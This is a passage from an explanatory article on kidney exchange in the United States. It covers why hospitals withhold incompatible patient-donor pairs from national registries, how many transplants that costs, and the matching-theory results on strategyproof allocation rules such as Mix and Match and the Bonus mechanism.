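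A hospital may also match its pairs better or worse than the registry does. San Antonio, later one of the most sophisticated single-hospital programmes, began with a Microsoft Access database and a simple sorting rule. But a hospital that works alone avoids shipping kidneys and coordinating with surgeons elsewhere, which may make it more productive than the curve implies. Agarwal and colleagues think it more likely that hospitals have worse matching software, which would make the true loss larger.

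The calculation holds the number of patients and donors fixed. With better rewards, hospitals might put more effort into finding donors and explaining exchange to patients, in which case the baseline would understate what a better system could achieve. A hospital that did no exchanges contributes nothing to the total, even if it had suitable pairs.

The simulation's assumptions about delays and failures matter less. In the appendix's alternative runs, the estimated national loss stays between about 470 and 520 transplants. The main uncertainty is therefore which patient-donor pairs hospitals had in their clinics and how many of those pairs reached a platform by some other route.

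The 240 or 500 transplants are the total lost to fragmentation, whatever its cause. That total covers pairs that hospitals kept because an internal exchange was better for their own patients, and pairs at hospitals that never considered joining a platform. Estimating how much of the loss comes from withholding requires knowing why hospitals behaved as they did.

### Why hospitals stayed out or held back

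Agarwal and colleagues reject outright the idea that hospitals care equally about all patients, because such hospitals would not have given so many O kidneys to patients who did not need them. The two remaining explanations, that hospitals favour their own patients and that they avoid costs, each fit part of the evidence.

Larger hospitals were more likely to use the registry. A hospital that did about 250 kidney transplants of all kinds a year had about an 80% chance of using it, compared with 30% for one that did about 50. Among members, though, larger hospitals carried out a smaller share of their exchanges through the registry.

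Large member hospitals behave as Ashlagi and Roth's model predicts. A large hospital has more patient-donor pairs, so it finds more exchanges among them and needs less outside help. It joins a national platform, matches the pairs it can internally, and submits the rest.

The model does not explain why most small hospitals stayed out. A hospital with few pairs can seldom match any of them internally, so it gives up almost nothing by reporting them and gains a chance at a transplant for each. If hospitals cared only about how many of their own patients receive kidneys, small hospitals should have been the most eager to join, and every hospital should have submitted at least the patients it could not match.

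Costs explain this better. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, so a hospital that expects one exchange a year would pay about $14,000 for it, while one that expects ten would pay about $5,000 each. The hospital must also test patients and donors for matches elsewhere, coordinate surgeries with other hospitals, and find staff time for the paperwork. In surveys that Agarwal and colleagues cite, transplant professionals often give these burdens as reasons for not taking part. The costs are small compared with the value of a transplant to the patient and the insurer, but the hospital bears them and receives only part of that value.

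Cost does not explain everything either. Five of the registry's potential members did more than 300 kidney transplants a year, so the annual fee should have mattered little to them. Jackson Memorial in Miami did not use the registry, and the University of California Davis Medical Center barely used it. UC San Francisco did between 50% and 60% of its exchange transplants through the registry, and UCLA and the University of Wisconsin each did more than 75% that way. Staff at Cornell, another heavy user, said a main reason for taking part was to contribute to a national pool. Some hospitals used optimisation software for their own exchanges and others matched pairs by hand, so habit and skill probably played a role.

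Hospitals can also make the same decision for different reasons. Suppose a transplant coordinator has an A–O pair and an A–A pair and trades them with each other. The coordinator may want to make sure that both of the hospital's own patients receive a kidney, or to avoid the fees and several weeks of arrangements with other hospitals. Either way, the federal record of the two transplants is the same and the O–A patient elsewhere goes without a kidney. The reason matters for the remedy, because paying a hospital's costs doesn't change a rule that gives it fewer transplants when it reports all its pairs.

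Agarwal and colleagues tried to estimate how much each of the two causes contributes. They could not measure how strongly hospitals would respond if the platform rewarded them for what their pairs add to the pool, so they tried a range of assumptions. Even when they assumed a strong response, the current rules accounted for a loss of at most 120 transplants a year, half of the cautious estimate of the total. Unless hospitals are far more responsive than they assumed, costs and other obstacles account for much of the rest. The result depends on an approximation that becomes less reliable for large responses, so it is stronger evidence that both causes matter than it is for any exact split.

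None of these records shows a hospital withholding a pair. The federal database includes a patient and donor in an exchange only after a transplant, and the registry's files begin when a hospital registers a pair. A pair that a hospital kept and never matched appears in neither. Agarwal and colleagues say they could not test whether hospitals submit only the pairs they cannot match, because they did not have data on each hospital's whole pool. Withholding is an inference from the O kidneys, the antibody scores and the behaviour of large members. The inference is strong for some hospitals, but it does not give the number of pairs withheld. Counting the withheld pairs would require hospitals' internal lists of incompatible pairs, with the dates on which staff registered each pair or arranged an internal exchange.

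### What has changed since 2014

The number of US kidney exchange transplants rose from about 400 in 2008 to 800 in 2014 and was still about 800 in 2017. By 2024 it had roughly doubled to about 1,500, or 23.4% of the 6,419 living-donor transplants US hospitals carried out that year, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Living donation as a whole grew much less and has not returned to its 2019 peak of 6,867. There were 6,521 living donations in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026).

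The National Kidney Registry has also grown quickly. It reported 1,439 transplants in 2023 (National Kidney Registry, 2024) and 1,744 in 2024, and it expected to handle about 30% of all US living-donor transplants in 2025.

These totals do not give the National Kidney Registry's share of kidney exchange. Its 1,744 transplants in 2024 are more than the roughly 1,500 exchange transplants that all US hospitals performed that year. The registry counts "facilitated transplants", which include some direct donations, in which a donor gives to the intended patient without a swap (National Kidney Registry, 2024). Agarwal and colleagues' figure of about a third for 2014 covers only exchange transplants, so the newer totals cannot show whether that share has risen.

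*A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* reports that the United States still has several independent registries, with the National Kidney Registry the dominant one. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that dividing exchanges among a few large platforms would lose few transplants, and they attribute the market's losses to hospitals that arrange exchanges outside all of the platforms.

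In 2021, 40% of US transplant programmes reported no kidney exchanges, according to Garg, Thiessen and colleagues in *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States*. They call for research into what keeps individual centres from taking part. The 40% is a share of all programmes, whereas the 41.4% that used the registry in the earlier study is a share of the hospitals that did exchanges, so the two figures cannot be read as a trend. The counts also do not show whether a programme refers its incompatible pairs to another hospital.

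Garg and colleagues found that sensitised patients receive a smaller share of exchange transplants than they did in 2013. Federal data also show a decline. Between 2008 and 2014, about 9% of exchange recipients had a PRA score above 90. In 2024, 9.3% of adult recipients had a score of 80 or more on a similar measure, so the share above 90 must have been smaller.

This could mean that hospitals have started to submit their easy pairs, but Garg and colleagues offer other explanations. In December 2014 the national system changed its rules for kidneys from deceased donors, and the share going to the most sensitised patients rose sharply, so these patients have had less need of an exchange since then. Exchanges also include more compatible pairs than before, and the patients in those pairs tend to have few antibodies.

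The National Kidney Registry still facilitates living-donor transplants for about half of the country's patients with an antibody score above 80, according to its *Outcomes Report* (2025). It expected to handle about 26% of all US living-donor transplants in 2024, so sensitised patients are heavily over-represented among its recipients. Because this compares the registry with all living-donor transplants and not with other exchanges, it does not show whether the gap in antibody scores that Agarwal and colleagues found has narrowed. The over-representation could reflect hospitals keeping their easy pairs, or just sensitised patients' need for a large pool.

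The growth in compatible pairs is more directly relevant to the incentive to withhold pairs. Compatible pairs, which join an exchange only to get a better match, were uncommon in exchanges when Ashlagi and Roth wrote in 2014. More than 20 hospitals now use a registry system that looks for better matches for these pairs. The registry says the type O donors in these pairs have cut the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5.

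More O donors in the pool raise an O–A pair's chance of a match, so a hospital gives up less by reporting an A–O pair and an O–A pair instead of trading them with each other. But the incentive to trade them internally would disappear only if compatible pairs made O donors plentiful, and the hospital would still have to pay the fees.

The new figures cannot show how much of this growth came from hospitals that stopped matching their easy-to-match pairs internally. The federal database that Agarwal and colleagues used did not record which platform arranged an exchange, and Garg and colleagues still ask for more detailed and accurate national data. Updating the 62% and 22.8% figures would again require the platforms' own files.

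## What no matching rule can guarantee

Hospitals withhold pairs partly because of fees and paperwork, which a platform can reduce. The matching rule can also give them a reason to withhold, so a designer would like a rule under which no hospital ever gains by doing so. Under both guarantees described earlier, one for all of a hospital's pairs and one for its under-demanded pairs, a hospital could still sometimes gain by withholding. In unpublished notes from 2007, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proved that any rule must either allow such gains or arrange fewer transplants than possible in some pools, even if the platform allows only two-way exchanges. Ashlagi and Roth give a proof that needs just seven pairs.

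No individually rational matching rule can be both maximal and strategyproof. An allocation is maximal if no other allocation matches all the same pairs and at least one more. When every exchange involves two pairs, a maximal allocation also produces the largest possible number of transplants.

### Seven pairs in a line

Seven pairs are in a line, numbered 1 to 7, and each can trade only with its neighbours. Hospital a owns pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital b owns pairs 2, 3 and 7. Seven is odd, so at least one pair goes without a kidney. A maximal allocation leaves out exactly one pair, which must be odd-numbered. Leaving out an even-numbered pair would split the line into two pieces with an odd number of pairs each, and each piece would have a pair left over.

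That leaves four possible allocations.

| Pair left out | Exchanges | Transplants at a | Transplants at b | Who gains by hiding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | 3 | 3 | a, by hiding 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 1–2, 4–5, 6–7 | 4 | 2 | b, by hiding 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1–2, 3–4, 6–7 | 3 | 3 | a, by hiding 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 4 | 2 | b, by hiding 2 and 3 |

Suppose the rule leaves out pair 1 or pair 5, so that hospital a gets three transplants. Hospital a can hide pairs 5 and 6. Pair 7 could trade only with pair 6, so the only maximal allocation of the reported pairs is now 1–2 and 3–4, and a maximal rule has to choose it. Hospital a then gets kidneys for pairs 1 and 4 through the platform and trades 5 with 6 at home, for a total of four transplants.

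Now suppose the rule leaves out pair 3 or pair 7, so that hospital b gets two transplants. Hospital b can hide pairs 2 and 3, which isolates pair 1. The only maximal allocation is then 4–5 and 6–7. Hospital b gets a kidney for pair 7 through the platform and matches pairs 2 and 3 internally, for three transplants instead of two.

Every maximal rule therefore rewards one of the hospitals for withholding pairs. This happens even though all four allocations are individually rational, giving each hospital at least the two transplants it could do alone. Allowing longer exchanges would not help, because no three pairs in the line can form a ring.

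If one hospital hides its two pairs, it gains one transplant and the other hospital loses one, so the total stays at six. If each hospital hid its two pairs, the platform would see only pairs 1, 4 and 7, which cannot trade with each other, and the total would fall to four.

### Where one half and seven eighths come from

A platform might accept fewer transplants in return for full reporting. Ashlagi and Roth show that an individually rational, strategyproof rule cannot guarantee more than half of the largest possible number of transplants if it is deterministic, meaning that the same reports always produce the same allocation. If the rule can use chance, the limit is 7/8.

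Both figures come from the same seven pairs. Given the full pool, a deterministic strategyproof rule leaves at least one pair unmatched, so either hospital a gets at most three transplants or hospital b gets at most two.

Suppose hospital a gets at most three transplants. In the smaller pool of pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the best allocation has two exchanges, 1–2 and 3–4. If the rule carried out both, hospital a could get four transplants in the full pool by hiding pairs 5 and 6. A strategyproof rule can therefore carry out at most one of them, at most half the optimum. If hospital b falls short instead, the same argument applies to the pool of pairs 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, where the rule cannot carry out both 4–5 and 6–7.

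The rule wastes these transplants even when every hospital is honest. A hospital that has only pairs 1 and 4 sends the same report as one that has four pairs and hides two. The allocator cannot tell the two hospitals apart, so whatever it does to remove the incentive to hide pairs also applies to the honest hospital.

A rule that uses chance can spread the shortfall. The two hospitals' expected transplants add up to at most six, so either a expects at most 3.5 or b expects at most 2.5. Suppose it is a. By hiding pairs 5 and 6, hospital a secures two transplants at home. Let q be the probability that the rule carries out both exchanges in the smaller pool, which would give a two more. Hiding must not raise a's expected total above 3.5, so

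2 + 2q ≤ 3.5,

and q is at most 3/4. The rest of the time the rule carries out at most one exchange. The expected number of exchanges is then at most

2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 7/4,

out of a possible 2, which gives 7/8.

The 2010 version of *Mix and Match* gave this limit as 3/4, and Ashlagi and colleagues corrected it in the 2015 journal version. The 3/4 limit would follow if the rule always matched at least one of hospital a's pairs in the smaller pool. But the rule can choose the exchange 2–3, which matches none of hospital a's pairs and so gives it no reason to hide any.

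### How far the gaps have closed

The 7/8 limit can be lowered. If hospital b is the one that falls short, the same calculation gives a limit of 3/4, because the smaller pool contains only one of b's pairs and the condition becomes 2 + q ≤ 2.5. *An improved 2-agent kidney exchange mechanism* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia, 2015) analysed the seven pairs more closely and lowered the general limit for rules that use chance to 4/5. The paper also gives a rule for two hospitals that guarantees 2/3, the first to exceed the one-half limit on deterministic rules.

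The table gives the position for two-way exchanges, as shares of the largest possible number of transplants.

| | Best guarantee of a known strategyproof rule | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule, two hospitals | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deterministic rule, three or more hospitals | none found | 1/2 |
| Rule using chance, two hospitals | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Rule using chance, three or more hospitals | 1/2 | 4/5 |

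Only the first row is settled. For three or more hospitals, Ashlagi and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that no deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees any fixed share of the optimum, however small. They also conjectured that, for two hospitals, a coin toss between two simple rules would guarantee 3/4 of the optimum without giving either hospital a reason to hide pairs. Caragiannis and colleagues refuted the second conjecture with a nine-pair example in which one of the hospitals always gains by hiding two pairs.

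The gaps do not seem to have narrowed since 2015. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus, 2025) still gives 1/2 and 7/8 as the known figures in its review of this literature, although the 4/5 limit is tighter.

A hospital gains only one transplant by hiding pairs in the seven-pair pool, but the gain can be much larger in other pools. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) proves that every deterministic rule has a family of bad pools. In a bad pool of n pairs, either the rule falls short of a benchmark by about n/6 transplants or a hospital gains about n/6 by hiding a single pair. With 600 pairs, that is about 100 transplants. Allowing hospitals a small gain from withholding pairs therefore does not get around the theorem in the worst case, though it may be enough in pools that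 look like real ones. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) instead relaxes strategyproofness on the ground that a hospital would find it difficult to work out which pairs to hide.

### Patients who hide donors and hospitals that hide pairs

*Pairwise Kidney Exchange*, a 2005 paper by Roth and colleagues, is about a patient who has several willing donors and might hide some of them. Its result does not cover a hospital with several pairs, so it does not contradict the theorem. Csáji and colleagues describe the paper's rule as one under which "revealing all available pairs is a dominant strategy", which would contradict the theorem if read literally.

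The 2005 rule is a priority rule for two-way exchanges. It goes down a ranked list of patients and selects each one it can match without dropping anyone already selected. A patient may register several donors, but at most one gives a kidney.

A patient who has no match cannot get a kidney by hiding a donor. None of the patient's donors is giving a kidney, so the allocation is still possible after one of them withdraws. The withdrawal creates no new exchanges, so the allocation that the rule ranked highest still ranks highest, and the patient still has no match.

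The same rule fails for hospitals. Suppose it ranks the patients in the line from 1 to 7. It matches the first six and leaves out pair 7, so hospital b gets two transplants. If b hides pairs 2 and 3, the rule matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and b trades 2 with 3 internally, for a total of three. The argument that patients can't game the rule doesn't apply here because pairs 2 and 3 were part of the chosen allocation. Hiding them forces the rule to pick another, which happens to include pair 7. Hospital b loses nothing by hiding them, since they can trade with each other, but a patient has no such fallback because the patient's own donor is incompatible.

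Even for patients, the guarantee depends on the kind of exchange. Csáji and colleagues cite a result by Sönmez and Ünver that no rule is both strategyproof and Pareto-optimal once a platform allows longer cycles or chains. (An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (Biro et al., 2023) studies patients who rank the kidneys they could receive. Under the allocation it examines, a patient who brings a more desirable donor never does worse if exchanges can be any length. The paper gives examples where this fails when exchange length is limited, as it is in practice.

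The guarantee also depends on using at most one donor per patient. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a patient can register two donors and both may give. One takes part in an exchange that brings the patient a kidney, and the other starts a chain that helps somebody else. In simulations where 20% of patients had two donors, allowing both to give served 9% to 14% more patients than using one donor each.

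A patient without a match still gains nothing by hiding a donor, for the same reason as before, provided that the rule breaks ties consistently. But a patient who would get a kidney anyway now has a reason to hide a second donor, since that spares the donor an operation. Suppose two patients can trade with each other, and each has a second donor who could help one more patient. The best allocation serves all four. If one trader hides their second donor, the trade is still the only way to serve anybody, so any rule that serves someone carries it out. The trader still gets a kidney, but one of the other patients no longer does.

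No deterministic rule that removes this incentive can guarantee more than half of the optimum in their model. Platforms can guarantee half by never using more than one donor per patient, but this gives up the benefit of the second donor. The one-half limit for hospitals is separate and comes from hidden pairs.

In theory, randomization removes almost all of the loss. The allocator cancels the whole round with a very small probability, which rises slightly with each donor missing from the reports. Hiding a donor then lowers the patient's own chance of a kidney, while the expected number of transplants stays as close to the maximum as the designer likes. But the closer it is, the smaller the penalty for hiding a donor, so the scheme works only if patients care more about a tiny risk to their own transplant than about sparing a relative an operation.

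### What individual rationality costs by itself

The limits above apply to rules that remove every reason for hospitals to withhold patient-donor pairs. Individual rationality is a weaker requirement because it only guarantees each hospital at least as many transplants as it could do alone. Meeting it can leave the total number of transplants unchanged or greatly reduce it, depending on the length of exchanges and the structure of the pool.

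When only two-way exchanges are allowed, guaranteeing each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange internally does not reduce the total. The allocator can start from each hospital's best internal exchanges and always reach the largest total without dropping a pair that already has a match, although some pairs change partners. In the line of seven, the hospitals' internal exchanges might be 5–6 and 2–3. The allocator can replace 2–3 with 1–2 and 3–4, which brings the total to six transplants, and pairs 2, 3, 5 and 6 all keep a match.

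Groups of hospitals can receive a similar promise without losing transplants. An allocation is in the *core* if no group of hospitals could leave and do better by trading among themselves. Csáji and colleagues show that, for two-way exchanges, if the core contains any allocation, it contains one with the largest possible number of transplants. But an allocation in the core can still reward withholding. All four allocations in the table for the line of seven are in the core, and each gives one hospital a reason to hide two pairs.

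When exchanges can include three or more pairs, keeping the promise can greatly reduce the number of transplants. If k is the maximum number of pairs in an exchange, the best individually rational allocation may reach only 1/(k − 1) of the largest possible total, which is half for three-way exchanges and a third for four-way ones.

In the worst case for k = 3, hospital a has three pairs that can trade in a ring. Two of them could instead join separate three-way exchanges, each with two pairs from other hospitals. Those two exchanges give six transplants, but hospital a gets only two of them and could have had three alone. It can get three only by carrying out its internal ring, which uses both of the pairs that the other hospitals need. Hospital a then gains one transplant and the other hospitals lose four, so the total falls from six to three.

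The loss cannot be worse than this if the platform keeps adding exchanges until none fits. Each exchange in the best allocation then shares a pair with some exchange the platform chose, since otherwise the platform could add it. A chosen ring of k pairs can block at most k − 1 exchanges. If it blocked k, one for each of its pairs, the platform could replace the ring with those k exchanges and match the same pairs and more. A ring that provides k transplants therefore displaces at most k(k − 1).

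The average loss from requiring individual rationality is far smaller than the worst-case loss. Ashlagi and Roth compared the largest allocation with the largest individually rational one in simulations with three-way exchanges and about ten pairs per hospital.

| Hospitals | Largest total | Largest individually rational total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.07 | 6.91 | 0.16 (2.3%) |
| 6 | 27.92 | 27.31 | 0.61 (2.2%) |
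| 10 | 52.44 | 51.72 | 0.72 (1.4%) |
| 16 | 88.81 | 88.08 | 0.73 (0.8%) |

With 16 hospitals, the promise reduces the total by less than one transplant, while withholding by every hospital reduced it by about 12 in the same set of simulations. The two losses are not directly comparable, because the 88.08 figure assumes full reporting, which the promise alone does not ensure.

The worst case and the average differ so much because a large random pool has many pairs of each common type, which can substitute for one another. In the worst case, hospital a's pairs are the only ones that can complete the other hospitals' exchanges. A large random pool has more O–A pairs than A–O pairs, so the allocator must leave some O–A pairs out. It can choose to match the ones whose hospitals could have matched them internally, and the total number of matches stays the same.

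Ashlagi and Roth prove that, in almost every large pool, keeping the promise reduces the number of transplants by little more than one for each AB–O pair, or about 1% of the pool. Their allocation matches each AB–O pair in a two-way exchange with an O–AB pair that some hospital might have matched internally, instead of using the AB–O pair in the three-way exchange described earlier. They find it hard to regret this loss, since the O–AB patients would otherwise get no kidneys.

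The proof requires that hospitals are not too large. For each under-demanded type, such as O–A, the pairs of that type that a hospital can match internally must on average be fewer than its pairs of the opposite type, such as A–O. Otherwise the promises could add up to more O kidneys than the pool contains. In simulations, this condition held for hospital sizes up to at least 70 pairs. When Ashlagi and Roth wrote, no hospital had enrolled more than 10 pairs in a month with either of the two large platforms.

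The proof also relies on compatible partners being plentiful. Highly sensitised patients have few substitute donors, which brings the pool closer to the worst case. Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that real pools are much sparser than the ones in their theorems, so the loss from keeping the promise may be higher than 1%.

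## Matching rules that make full reporting worthwhile

The seven-pair line shows that no maximal, individually rational rule can always make full reporting a best choice, so a designer has to relax at least one of these requirements. Mix and Match never rewards a hospital for hiding pairs, but in the worst case it loses half of the possible transplants. The Bonus mechanism loses only about 1% of them, but it protects against withholding only approximately and only in large pools. Later proposals address chains and hospitals that back out of a proposed exchange, which neither rule covers. All of these rules change only which exchanges the allocator picks, without using payments or records of what hospitals did in earlier rounds.

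### Mix and Match

Ashlagi and colleagues start with two hospitals and two-way exchanges. The allocator calculates the largest number of internal exchanges each hospital could carry out. Among the allocations that include that many internal exchanges for each hospital, it then picks the one with the most exchanges overall.

In the line of seven, hospital a owns pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital b owns pairs 2, 3 and 7. Hospital b's only internal exchange is 2–3, and hospital a can do either 4–5 or 5–6. The allocator chooses 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, which gives each hospital three transplants. Under a rule that always maximizes the number of transplants, hospital a could gain by hiding pairs 5 and 6, because the allocator would then break up 2–3 to match pairs 1 and 4. Under this rule, 2–3 goes ahead whatever hospital a reports. If hospital a hides pairs 5 and 6, it gets no transplants through the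 allocator and can only do 5–6 internally, for a total of two transplants instead of three.

The rule has a drawback when hospital a isn't hiding any pairs. If hospital a really owned only pairs 1 and 4, the allocator would still match pair 2 with pair 3 and carry out one exchange where two were possible.

The same rule fails with three hospitals. Suppose there are ten pairs in a line, and each can trade only with its neighbours. Hospital x owns pairs 3 and 8, y owns 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, and z owns 2 and 9. The allocator breaks ties in favour of x, then y, then z. If everyone reports fully, the allocator must carry out y's internal exchanges, 4–5 and 6–7. Pair 2 could then trade with 1 or 3, and pair 9 with 8 or 10. The tie-break favours x, so 2 trades with 3 and 9 trades with 8, which leaves y with four transplants.

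If hospital y hides pairs 5 and 6, the line splits into two pieces of four pairs each, and the allocator can match every reported pair (1–2, 3–4, 7–8 and 9–10). Hospital y then matches 5 with 6 internally and gets six transplants in total.

Hospital y gains because each piece leads from y through the two other hospitals and back to y. Each piece contains three exchanges between hospitals, and the allocator can use the first and last, which both help y. Mix and Match blocks this kind of gain by dividing the hospitals into two groups.

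1. The allocator flips a coin for each hospital to decide which group it joins.
2. It allows internal exchanges and exchanges between hospitals in different groups. It bars exchanges between two hospitals in the same group.
3. It considers only allocations that include the largest possible number of internal exchanges for every hospital.
4. Among these it picks the one with the most exchanges, and breaks ties by a fixed order of hospitals that puts one group ahead of the other.

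However the coins fall, at least two of the three hospitals in the example share a group, so the allocator can't carry out one of the three kinds of exchange that hospital y's trick relies on.

The proof that a hospital never gains by hiding pairs compares what it gets by reporting everything with what it gets by hiding some pairs, including the exchanges it arranges internally. Where the two allocations differ, the pairs form strings in which exchanges from one allocation alternate with exchanges from the other. Every pair in the middle of a string gets a kidney in both allocations, so only the pairs at the ends can affect the comparison.

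If hiding pairs leaves the hospital with fewer internal exchanges, the hospital loses at least two transplants and can win back at most two through exchanges with other hospitals. A string can only cross from one group to the other, so if it leaves the hospital and later returns, it crosses an even number of times. If it left through an exchange from one allocation, it must return through an exchange from the other. These two exchanges cancel out, so the hospital can make a net gain only at the two ends of a string. If both allocations have the same number of internal exchanges, any gain would mean that the allocator had missed a larger allocation or broken a tie against its own order.

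This argument holds for every outcome of the coin flips, so a hospital that knew its group in advance would still do best to report everything. The hospital doesn't need to know anything about the other hospitals' pairs, and the designer doesn't need to know how common each blood type is.

### Why Mix and Match keeps half the transplants

Mix and Match loses transplants in two ways. An internal exchange can displace two exchanges with other hospitals, so giving priority to internal exchanges could by itself halve the total. The coin flips also rule out any given exchange between hospitals half the time. If the two effects multiplied, only a quarter of the transplants would remain.

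They don't multiply, because the allocator would have had to bar half of the displaced exchanges anyway. Count each internal exchange as 1, and each exchange between hospitals as 1/2, its chance of being allowed. Replacing two exchanges between hospitals with one internal exchange then leaves the count unchanged. If the largest allocation has I internal exchanges and E exchanges between hospitals, the average number that Mix and Match carries out is at least

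I + E/2,

which is at least half of I + E.

The rule can produce only half the possible transplants. Suppose four pairs are in a line, each able to trade only with its neighbors, with the middle two at one hospital and the outer two at another. The allocator always trades the middle pairs with each other, which gives two transplants. Trading each outer pair with the middle pair next to it would give four.

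The average loss should be much smaller. In 2010, Ashlagi and colleagues guessed that it would be a few percent in a large pool, where a patient barred from one hospital's donors can usually find another donor. In the journal version's simulations with realistic blood types, the rule came much closer to the optimum than its worst-case guarantee requires.

Ashlagi and colleagues doubted that hospitals would accept the rule. A transplant director would have to believe that refusing to trade with about half of the other hospitals is best for the patients. The rule also handles only two-way exchanges and cannot arrange chains.

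The number of transplants a hospital gets can also vary widely with the coin flips. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* gives an example with two hospitals, where each hospital's pairs can trade only with the other's. If each hospital has 30 pairs, each gets 30 transplants when the coin flips put the hospitals in different groups and none when they are in the same group.

The paper's remedy is to run the rule twice, combine the results into two new allocations, and pick one of them at random. The new allocations have the same total as before, but each hospital's number of transplants differs by at most two between them. In the example, if one run gives 30 exchanges and the other gives none, the new allocations have 15 each. Repeating the procedure reduces the variance of each hospital's number of transplants to just over 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4. The averages stay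 the same, so hospitals still have no reason to hide pairs.

The paper also gives a version without randomness, in which a hospital can gain at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ transplants by hiding pairs, where m is the number of hospitals. The bound grows slowly with m, but for the 164 US hospitals in Agarwal and colleagues' estimate it is 16 transplants. Many hospitals perform fewer than that through exchange in a year, so the bound gives little protection at this scale.

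### The Bonus mechanism

Mike Rees, the director of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, told Ashlagi and Roth that competition from matches at hospitals was "becoming a real problem". Ashlagi and Roth proposed the Bonus mechanism in response. It uses what is known about blood types and aims for an approximate equilibrium instead of strategyproofness.

The mechanism has three steps, all of which use two-way exchanges.

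1. It matches as many self-demanded pairs as possible with each other, for example A–A with A–A.
2. It matches A–B pairs with B–A pairs, with priority for those that their own hospitals could have matched.
3. It matches over-demanded pairs with the opposite under-demanded type, for example A–O with O–A. A lottery decides which under-demanded pairs get a place.

In the third step, the allocator splits the hospitals into two halves and matches the over-demanded pairs from each half with under-demanded pairs from the other. The split simplifies the proof, because a hospital's report then doesn't change how many places its own under-demanded pairs compete for.

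The lottery for O–A pairs has as many places as there are A–O pairs to match them with. Each hospital first gets a guaranteed place for every O–A pair it could have matched internally. The allocator then puts one ball in a bin for each reported O–A pair, including those that already have a place, and draws balls until all the places are full. When it draws a hospital's ball, the hospital gets a place for another of its O–A pairs, if it has one left.

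A hospital's bonus comes from the balls for pairs that already have a place. These balls restore the chance the hospital would have had by holding an easy pair in reserve.

Ashlagi and Roth test the mechanism on the hospital that gained by keeping a pair in reserve. The hospital has one A–O pair, a1, which can trade with either of its O–A pairs, a2 and a3. The rest of the pool has two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs, all at different hospitals. For simplicity, the example leaves out the division of hospitals into halves and assumes that every O–A pair with a place finds a compatible donor.

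If the hospital hides a1, the allocator fills two places from six balls. Afterwards, the hospital can trade a1 with an O–A pair that didn't get a place. If the hospital reports a1, there are three places. The hospital gets one automatically, say for a2, and the allocator fills the other two from the same six balls.

| The hospital's balls in the first two draws | Probability | Transplants if it hides a1 | Transplants if it reports a1 |
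|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12/30 | 2 | 2 |
| One | 16/30 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2/30 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 2 8/15 | 2 9/15 |

Reporting a1 is better for the hospital than hiding it only when the allocator draws both of the hospital's balls. In that case, if the hospital had hidden a1, both O–A pairs would have places and a1 would have no partner at home.

Without the bonus ball, only five balls would be in the draw for the last two places, and a3 would get one with probability 2/5. The hospital would then expect 2 6/15 transplants from reporting a1 and would do better to hide a1.

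The reward for reporting is small. For a hospital like this one, it equals the chance of drawing both balls. If an O–A pair in a large pool has a one-in-nine chance of a place, that is about 1/81, or 0.012 of a transplant. A hospital with only one A–O pair and one O–A pair gets two transplants whether it reports them or matches them at home. The mechanism removes the penalty for reporting easy pairs, but its reward is too small to cover a platform's fees and paperwork.

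### When the Bonus mechanism works

Ashlagi and Roth prove that full reporting by every hospital is an approximate equilibrium under the Bonus mechanism, and that a hospital's possible gain from hiding pairs shrinks towards zero as the number of hospitals grows. In almost every large pool, the loss in transplants is about 1% of the pool. Requiring only individual rationality leads to about the same loss, and in both cases it comes from using AB–O pairs in two-way exchanges.

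The theorem's limit on hospital size is stricter than the one for individual rationality. For each under-demanded type, the most pairs of that type that a hospital could match at home must, on average, be fewer than its pairs of the opposite type. A hospital can break this condition with three-way rings. For example, an A–O pair, an O–B pair and a B–A pair can trade in a ring, so the patient in the O–B pair gets a kidney even if the hospital has no B–O pair.

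In simulations, hospitals with up to at least 30 pairs met the stricter condition, compared with 70 for the earlier one. Ashlagi and Roth think the largest US hospitals may not meet the stricter condition, but they conjecture the theorem holds without it. In their simulations, hospitals of various average sizes didn't gain by withholding pairs under the mechanism, which supports the conjecture.

The Bonus mechanism differs from a similar rule by Panos Toulis and David Parkes in its size condition. Ashlagi and Roth say that the Toulis-Parkes rule assumes hospitals so large that each one's own pool resembles a small copy of the national pool, and object that such hospitals would hardly need a national platform. The rule also assumes that hospitals hide only sets of pairs that can trade with each other, which excludes the reserve strategy.

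The theorem gives only an approximate equilibrium, so it applies to hospitals that judge their chances from typical pools. A hospital that knew the pool was short of a particular type that week might still gain by hiding a pair.

The mechanism uses blood type to tell easy-to-match pairs from hard-to-match ones, which works badly for highly sensitised patients. A hospital might earn a guaranteed place for an O–A pair whose patient has antibodies against nearly every donor, and that place would be worth little. Ashlagi and Roth suggest that a platform could adapt the lottery to its data on which pairs are easy to match, but they don't prove anything about that version.

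### Chains that a hospital can cut short

A chain gives hospitals another way to depart from the allocator's plan. When the chain reaches one of a hospital's pairs, the patient receives a kidney before the donor gives one. The hospital can then use that donor for its own other patients and tell the platform that the donor backed out. In *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model*, Avrim Blum and Paul Gölz look for a rule under which a hospital gains at most negligibly from hiding pairs or diverting a chain.

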